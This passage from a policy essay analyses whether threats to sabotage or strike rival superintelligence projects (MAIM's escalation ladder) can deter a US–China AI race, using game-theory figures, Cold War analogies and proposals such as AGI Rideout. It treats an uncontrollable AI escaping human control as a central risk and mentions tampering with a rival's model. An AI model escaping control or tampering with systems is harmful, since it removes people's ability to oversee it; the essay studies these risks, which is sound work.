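These are one researcher's judgments, and the steps affect one another. Delaney points out that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. He also thinks attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already at war over Taiwan.

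### When both sides have everything to lose

People who argue from survival usually assume that the threatening country has more at stake than its rival, and therefore more resolve. But a rival that is building superintelligence may think its own survival depends on finishing first, particularly if it suspects the threatening country of running a secret project.

Under Powell's formula for resolve, the risk of war a government should accept depends partly on the loss it expects from giving way, so the probability of a disaster matters as well as its size. Suppose both countries would lose 1,000 in a war and neither would gain anything new by winning the dispute. The threatening government sees a 10 percent chance that it will lose 1,000 because of the project. It expects to lose 100 by giving way, so it should accept at most a 10 percent risk of war. If the other country would lose 200 by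 halting the project, it should accept up to 20 percent. The threatening government would therefore have to back down first, even though the disaster it fears is five times as large as the other side's loss.

The result could change if both countries halted. Delaney argues that the United States could still achieve most of its aims if neither country dominated, and that the American public does not especially want dominance. If the project's owner lost only 50 from a mutual halt, it should accept no more than a 5 percent risk of war, and the threat would be more likely to work. Delaney acknowledges that hawks in Washington might still prefer to fight because they thought yielding looked weak or because they wanted the prize.

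Fear of losing control can give the two sides a common interest. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a game-theory model of the race to include risks such as misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. It finds that these shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. If both governments thought a recursion would probably escape control, neither would want to start one, and each would mainly need evidence that the other had not started one. A threat is more useful against a government that does not share this fear, but that government is also more likely to regard the threat as a pretext.

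### Threatening a rival while racing it

A government that says superintelligence is too dangerous to build is harder to believe if it is building one. Mueller expects foreign audiences to judge a government by its actions when they conflict with its words.

However, a country that fears domination can race without hypocrisy, since it may be trying to build superintelligence first for the same reason that it threatens its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge that racing may be one of the few ways for a country to protect itself without cooperation. But racing is hard to reconcile with a fear that nobody could control the AI. A government could say, and might even believe, that its own developers are more careful than its rival's, but the rival probably would not believe it.

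Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. If the United States threatened to bomb Chinese data centers because superintelligence might escape human control, Chinese officials could reasonably cite both documents as grounds for doubting that it believed its own warning.

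China might be in a better position to make such a threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research from 2025 that found no good public evidence that China was pursuing a race to AGI. If China had held back, its government could more plausibly say it feared the technology. But American officials might take that restraint to mean that Chinese leaders did not take superintelligence seriously and would be very unlikely to fight a war over it.

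Racing also changes the other terms of the inequality. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while expanding its own, which would raise p. And a country that expects to catch up has less to fear from its rival's success, so D is lower.

Fearon considers the extreme case of the survival argument, in which AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. The only rational policy then, he writes, would be to try to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing for such power would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. So a government that races evidently assumes that the danger has some limit.

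### Promises of restraint

A country may attack a growing rival because the rival cannot commit to restraint once it is stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war over AGI is more plausible if countries cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination. If the leading country made a promise that a potential attacker believed, q would fall. In the case where force removes half the danger, lowering q from 10 to 5 percent would reduce the largest chance of retaliation the attacker would accept from 4.8 to 2.3 percent. The leading country could thus make an attack on its project less likely even without physical defenses.

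A country with a decisive advantage could break its promise, and nobody could punish it. Delaney suggests that American developers could train their AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block attempts to build another AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. A rival would also need a way to check that the rule existed and worked.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is more hopeful. It concedes that reassurance would be very difficult if other countries were confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it to trample them. But it considers it more realistic that they would be unsure of both, and argues that showing restraint could then keep their fear below the level that leads to war. This is plausible, because a government that is almost evenly divided between attacking and not attacking needs only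 a little reassurance to hold back.

### How quickly beliefs could change

Leaders who now dismiss superintelligence may soon stop doing so, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change too. Brundage observes that the Cold War balance took a long time to settle, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Delaney expects Chinese leaders' awareness to grow as AI has more visible effects. In the example with a 6.4 percent threshold, a demonstration alarming enough to raise a leader's estimate from 5 to 8 percent would make a strike worthwhile.

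A threat that seems empty today could therefore be real in a year, but it will deter the rival only if the rival notices the change in time. If leaders changed their minds privately over a few weeks, the rival might continue its project, still assuming that nobody would attack, leading to a war that neither side had expected. Leaders could reduce this danger by announcing in advance what evidence would persuade them to act, but those who regard superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to do so.

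A government also can't fully control how frightened its rival becomes. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, because an insecure rival might attack. But he notes that the US government has little influence over how people see AGI compared with American companies, which have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment.

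## Whether graduated sabotage avoids the problem

A government unsure how dangerous a rival's AI project is has options between ignoring it and bombing it. It can begin with something small, such as sabotage that sets the project back a few weeks, and do more if the rival carries on. NATO dealt with the weakness of massive retaliation similarly when it adopted flexible response, and MAIM's supporters hope that a graded set of attacks will make their threat believable too.

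### MAIM's escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the attacks that make up MAIM from least to most severe. Espionage comes first, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, kinetic strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Delaney gives a similar list but adds the assassination of leading researchers and, at the extreme, nuclear attacks. He thinks the more severe a tactic is, the much less likely China is to use it. He also mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars, which pressure a rival without attacking its AI projects.

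The reasoning is close to NATO's. A government risks little by taking a low step, so its rival can believe that it will, and once it has, the rival has some reason to expect the next one. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use escalating interventions to show growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. Delaney thinks this could help China in particular, because American officials have heard many Chinese warnings that led to little action.

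Threats to take the low steps are easier to believe because carrying them out has a smaller expected loss. In the invented figures used to compare the proposals, a government would lose 100 if its rival finished the project. Its expected loss would be 6 from covert sabotage and 55 from an airstrike on a cautious rival. An open cyberattack might fall in between, at 15, if carrying it out meant a loss of 3 and a 1.2 percent chance of starting a major war, with a loss of 1,000.

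### What a cheap step tells the rival

A low step is believable because it risks little, but that also makes it a weak signal. A government that would never bomb a data center might still be willing to spy on one. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI development, and that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of their job even when the stakes are low. They offer this as evidence that states will act. But if states do these things anyway, doing them is little evidence of what they would do next.

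Suppose American officials think there is a 30 percent chance that China would eventually strike a data center. Suppose also that a China willing to strike would first try covert sabotage 90 percent of the time, and that an unwilling China would still try it 60 percent of the time. If the officials discover Chinese sabotage, they should raise their estimate only to about 39 percent. An open cyberattack would be stronger evidence. If a willing China would launch one 80 percent of the time and an unwilling China only 10 percent, the estimate should rise from 30 percent to about 77 percent.

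A step therefore works as a signal only if a bluffing government would avoid it, usually because it is expensive or dangerous. A rival also has more reason to doubt beforehand that a government will take such a step. Kennedy's reinforcements in 1961 were expensive and public, and Soviet leaders could count them. None of the lowest steps on MAIM's ladder is expensive and visible in this way.

### Sabotage that nobody claims

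Covert sabotage can also fail as a signal, because the victim may not know who did it, or even that it happened. A developer whose training run goes badly may blame its own engineers. It would then lose some time without learning that a foreign government objects to its project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can trace the attack. This is true of deterrence by denial. If a company expects sabotage to make one in three large training runs fail, the next run is a worse investment, whichever country is responsible.

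But the company has to expect the sabotage, and it won't learn to do so from failures it attributes to bad luck. It also has to know what would make the sabotage stop. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to steer developers away from an intelligence recursion, but a developer cannot learn from an unexplained failure which of its methods prompted the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that early escalations can themselves signal that a line has been crossed, which requires the victim to know who sent the signal. Unattributed sabotage can still make a project fail, but most of what the escalation ladder adds to that depends on attribution.

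A government could try to get both advantages by denying the sabotage in public and admitting it in private. This might work. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that the US government usually identifies who is behind a major cyber operation but finds it harder to produce proof that the public will believe. American officials might then understand a Chinese warning while facing less public pressure to respond to it.

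American officials might also blame the wrong country. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has little hope of competing in AI. If American officials mistook Russian sabotage for Chinese, they would think China had escalated when it had not, and China could not stop the attacks by changing its own behavior.

Delaney also says that China might claim, truthfully or not, to have tampered with an American model. If the United States could no longer trust the model in military systems, it would lose part of the advantage that China feared. A false claim would be easy to make, but China would be confessing to sabotage, and American engineers would look hard for evidence that it was bluffing.

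### When the low steps are too weak

Even a rival that understands the message may carry on. MIRI's essay and tabletop exercises suggested that sabotage during training mostly causes delay, and a country that expects enormous gains will accept considerable delay. The government carrying out the sabotage must then decide whether to escalate.

Suppose it plans to try covert sabotage, then an open cyberattack, and then an airstrike, which is sure to work. If each of the two lower steps has a 30 percent chance of ending the project, the expected loss from the whole plan is

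6 + 0.7 × 15 + 0.49 × 55 ≈ 43

That is less than the 55 it would expect to lose by starting with the airstrike. If each lower step has only a 10 percent chance of working, the expected loss rises to about 64, and the government would do better to start with the airstrike. The break-even point is about 18 percent, so the ladder helps a government avoid dangerous acts only if the mild ones succeed reasonably often.

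The low steps also warn the rival, which may respond by spreading its training over more sites or fortifying them. If that cut an airstrike's chance of success from 100 to 50 percent, the strike would be worth only 50, less than its expected loss of 55, and the threat to strike would stop being credible. NATO had less of this problem, because fighting at the border did not make Soviet cities much harder to hit.

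Hendrycks and Khoja answer that if a rival fortifies its projects and refuses to negotiate despite earlier warnings, it has confirmed its hostile intentions, and other states could then "justifiably consider sober next steps." Such behavior would make an attack easier to justify to allies, but a country whose data centers are being sabotaged has good reason to protect them, whatever it plans to do with its AI.

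Graduated sabotage leaves the credibility problem unsolved at the top of the escalation ladder. Delaney argues that countries need not jump from words to nuclear strikes, since China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage and leave time to negotiate. That makes the first steps believable and gives both sides a chance to stop, but it doesn't make the last step less harmful to the country taking it. If Mazarr is right that only nuclear weapons could reach hundreds of AI-related targets, there is also a large gap near the top of the ladder. A country could strike a few large data centers with conventional weapons, but if that was not enough, it would face much the same choice as Eisenhower.

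### Retaliation for sabotage

Besides enduring the attacks or protecting itself, the target can threaten to retaliate, which raises the saboteur's expected loss at every step. If the target has an 80 percent chance of identifying the saboteur and can do 20 worth of damage in return, the saboteur's expected loss rises from 6 to 22. The saboteur might still accept that to avoid a loss of 100, but not if the sabotage only delays the project by a few weeks. A credible threat to retaliate for an airstrike could matter even more. If it raised the chance of a major war from 5 to 10 percent, the expected loss would rise to 105, and the strike would no longer be worthwhile.

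Gekker and colleagues point out that the United States has not said what it would do if a foreign government stole or sabotaged its AI systems. Most of those systems belong to private companies, so a foreign government can't assume that Washington would treat an attack on them as an attack on the country. Their agenda, which draws on interviews with more than 20 experts and leaders in government, industry and research, lists a national strategy for deterring such attacks among its top ten priorities. Without such a strategy, they argue, the United States would respond to incidents as they came and risk escalation without having deterred anyone. Something similar happened in 1958, when China began shelling Quemoy before Washington had made its position clear.

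They propose a graduated policy, in which the response to stealing a model might differ from the response to sabotaging a data center or coercing an employee. Their examples of responses are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which are much milder than the "massive retaliation" that Wildeford and Delaney mention. Most of the detailed policy would be classified, and a shorter public statement would leave the exact responses unclear.

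The National Security Council and Dulles made a similar division in 1953 and 1954, with a graded list of commitments in secret and a broad formula in public. The formula sounded so much more sweeping than the list that officials spent two months explaining it. Gekker and colleagues want the public statement to derive from the internal policy, which should reduce that risk. They also see a danger in saying too much, because a government that announces that certain AI facilities are important enough to defend tells its enemies which ones are worth attacking.

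A threat to retaliate for sabotage has to be credible, just as the threat of sabotage does. Nobody would believe a nuclear threat over a spoiled training run, but a rival might well believe that the United States would impose sanctions or sabotage a training run in return. Graduated threats therefore help the target as much as the attacker. If both sides can make believable threats at lower levels of escalation, they will probably sabotage each other a good deal.

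Root's simple model of the United States and China begins as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country gets 10 if neither sabotages the other and 5 if both do. If only one does, the saboteur gets 12 and the victim 3. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does (12 instead of 10, or 5 instead of 3), so both do it and get 5. Root finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that the two countries settle on mutual sabotage.

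The model supports MAIM's claim that threats of sabotage are credible, because each country has reason to carry them out. But it undermines the claim that these threats deter. A threat deters only if it is conditional, and a country that will be sabotaged whether or not it races has no reason to stop racing. In Root's extended versions, the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. So does repetition, even though it often makes cooperation easier by letting each side punish the other later. The model leaves out a great deal about real governments, but it is a useful warning that a credible threat of sabotage is not necessarily a deterrent.

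### The power grid and the Russian jets

MAIM does not specify exactly what would trigger an attack at each step. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this as strategic ambiguity. Their main example is the American power grid, which no rival has taken down even though the United States has not said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They also point to the law, where vague terms like "reasonable" still constrain what people do.

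The grid example shows that a government can leave a line vague without inviting the worst attacks. But blacking out much of the United States would be a sudden and obvious act that might kill many people, so a rival would know that it crossed even a vague line. It is less clear which smaller attacks would cross the line, and the vague line seems to have deterred those much less. Delaney describes cyberattacks as already normalized. Critics of massive retaliation predicted roughly this pattern, with large attacks deterred and small ones continuing. AI development mostly moves in small steps, so it looks more like the small attacks.

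The legal comparison has a different weakness. People learn what "reasonable" means because courts apply it to thousands of cases and publish the results, and someone who guesses wrong usually pays damages. The United States and China have no court to settle whether a training run was acceptable, and few cases to learn from. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they want governments to begin with ambiguous lines and clarify them through detailed talks. If those talks succeeded, deterrence would depend mostly on the clearer lines.

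Delaney offers a better example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would happen. Such flights are small, ambiguous challenges of the kind that troubled Dulles's critics, and the vague threat still seems to deter Russia somewhat.

NATO has advantages here that a government threatening an AI project would lack. Its forces would be firing over their own territory at an aircraft that radar can follow, and the loss of one drone is unlikely to start a war. Shooting it down would be a minor escalation, so the threat has few of the problems of a threat to bomb a foreign city or data center. Tolerating an incursion also matters less, because the aircraft leaves and the border stays where it was, whereas a company keeps whatever it learned during a month of research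 that its rival tolerated. The example is good support for ambiguous threats of small responses, but it offers little evidence about ambiguous threats of large ones.

### Whether chance could do the work

Schelling doubted that a country gained much by keeping an enemy guessing about its intentions, and thought a danger that neither side fully controlled would frighten the enemy more. Sabotage could create such a danger. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so the victim might see an attack as more serious than the attacker intended. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues expect each side to watch the other's AI work with near-paranoia, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

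They meant this as a criticism of MAIM, but Schelling argued that such a threat works because the danger is real. A leader who would never order an attack on Chinese cities could order a cyberattack on a Chinese data center, and Chinese leaders would have to consider how far the conflict might escalate.

His argument also depends on the danger falling when the other side gives in. The person rocking the boat stops once the other starts to row, and both can see that the rocking has stopped. But a country that halts an AI project may have no good way to prove it. If its rival suspects a secret project and keeps up the sabotage, halting has made the country very little safer.

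Time is a further difficulty. A shared risk puts pressure on both sides for as long as the crisis lasts, and in Powell's model it lasts until somebody backs down or disaster strikes. An AI developer can also end the crisis by finishing its project, after which it may be too strong to threaten. If the project needs six more months and the crisis carries a 1 percent risk of war each week, the developer has to accept a total risk of about 23 percent. A country that thinks it is three months from finishing has to accept only about 12 percent. To force a halt in time, the threatening government would have to create a much larger risk within a few weeks, which begins to look like the deliberate threat of war that Schelling was trying to replace.

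Clarifying the ladder also works against Schelling's method. The better each side understands which attacks are limited, the less likely they are to start a war by accident, but the less a small attack will frighten the other side. That is probably a good trade, given how destructive an accidental war would be. But attacks low on the ladder would then have to deter mainly through the damage they do to the project, and that damage may be modest.

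### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller, researchers at RAND, would rather rely less on threats to stop AI projects. Their proposal, AGI Rideout, draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give an adversary. Frelinger and Mueller say the aim is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave decision-makers as many options as possible, not to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

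This approach is attractive because the United States could do most of it without trusting China or guessing when AGI will arrive. A rival would have less reason to attempt a surprise attack on American AI if the attack could not cripple it, and the United States would have less reason to panic about a Chinese breakthrough if it could counter new Chinese weapons. Each advance in AI should then seem to threaten a smaller loss, so fewer advances would seem worth going to war to prevent.

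The strategy's main weakness is that it does not stop or slow the race. If the greatest danger is that somebody builds a system nobody can control, that danger remains, and a well-protected project would be harder for outsiders to stop. The strategy also depends on countering weapons that do not exist yet. That might be feasible if the weapons arrive one at a time, but it would be much less so if they arrive together after a recursion.

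### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr first proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. They could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would collect as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and, most importantly, make its society more resilient to the effects of AI. Resilience measures would include protecting power and water systems, training the population, and improving the control of AI models.

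Mazarr still wants the United States to keep the ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", so that nobody could expect to get away with an attack made possible by superintelligence. This is a threat to answer an attack, and the range of tools would let the United States fit its response to the offense. It is therefore much closer to flexible response than to massive retaliation or MAIM.

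He concedes that the promises are weak, because the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. They are also weakest when they matter most. A government can easily keep a promise not to attack when it thinks its rival is years from superintelligence. If it came to believe that the rival would soon be able to disarm it, the promise would give it only slightly more reason not to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja make a related objection, that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless somebody can detect and stop violations.

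Two parts of the plan also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each side would see less of what the other was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a secretive, heavily fortified race to produce panic and uncontrolled escalation. Mazarr answers that AI will advance gradually and unevenly enough to keep leaders calm, so a good deal of his strategy depends on that forecast.

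The choice between these approaches depends partly on which outcome people most want to avoid. Delaney compares a future in which MAIM leads to nuclear war, one in which it leads to a negotiated slowdown, and one in which China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. Someone who thinks that making AI safe is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but avoiding escalation would matter most to someone who thinks a nuclear war would be far worse than an American superintelligence.

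Delaney recommends research on verification whichever of these approaches a government prefers. A country that had halted its project under threat could use verification to show that no further sabotage was needed. Under Mazarr's plan, reliable inspections would let each government check whether the other was close to a dangerous breakthrough, so each would have less reason to break its promise out of fear.
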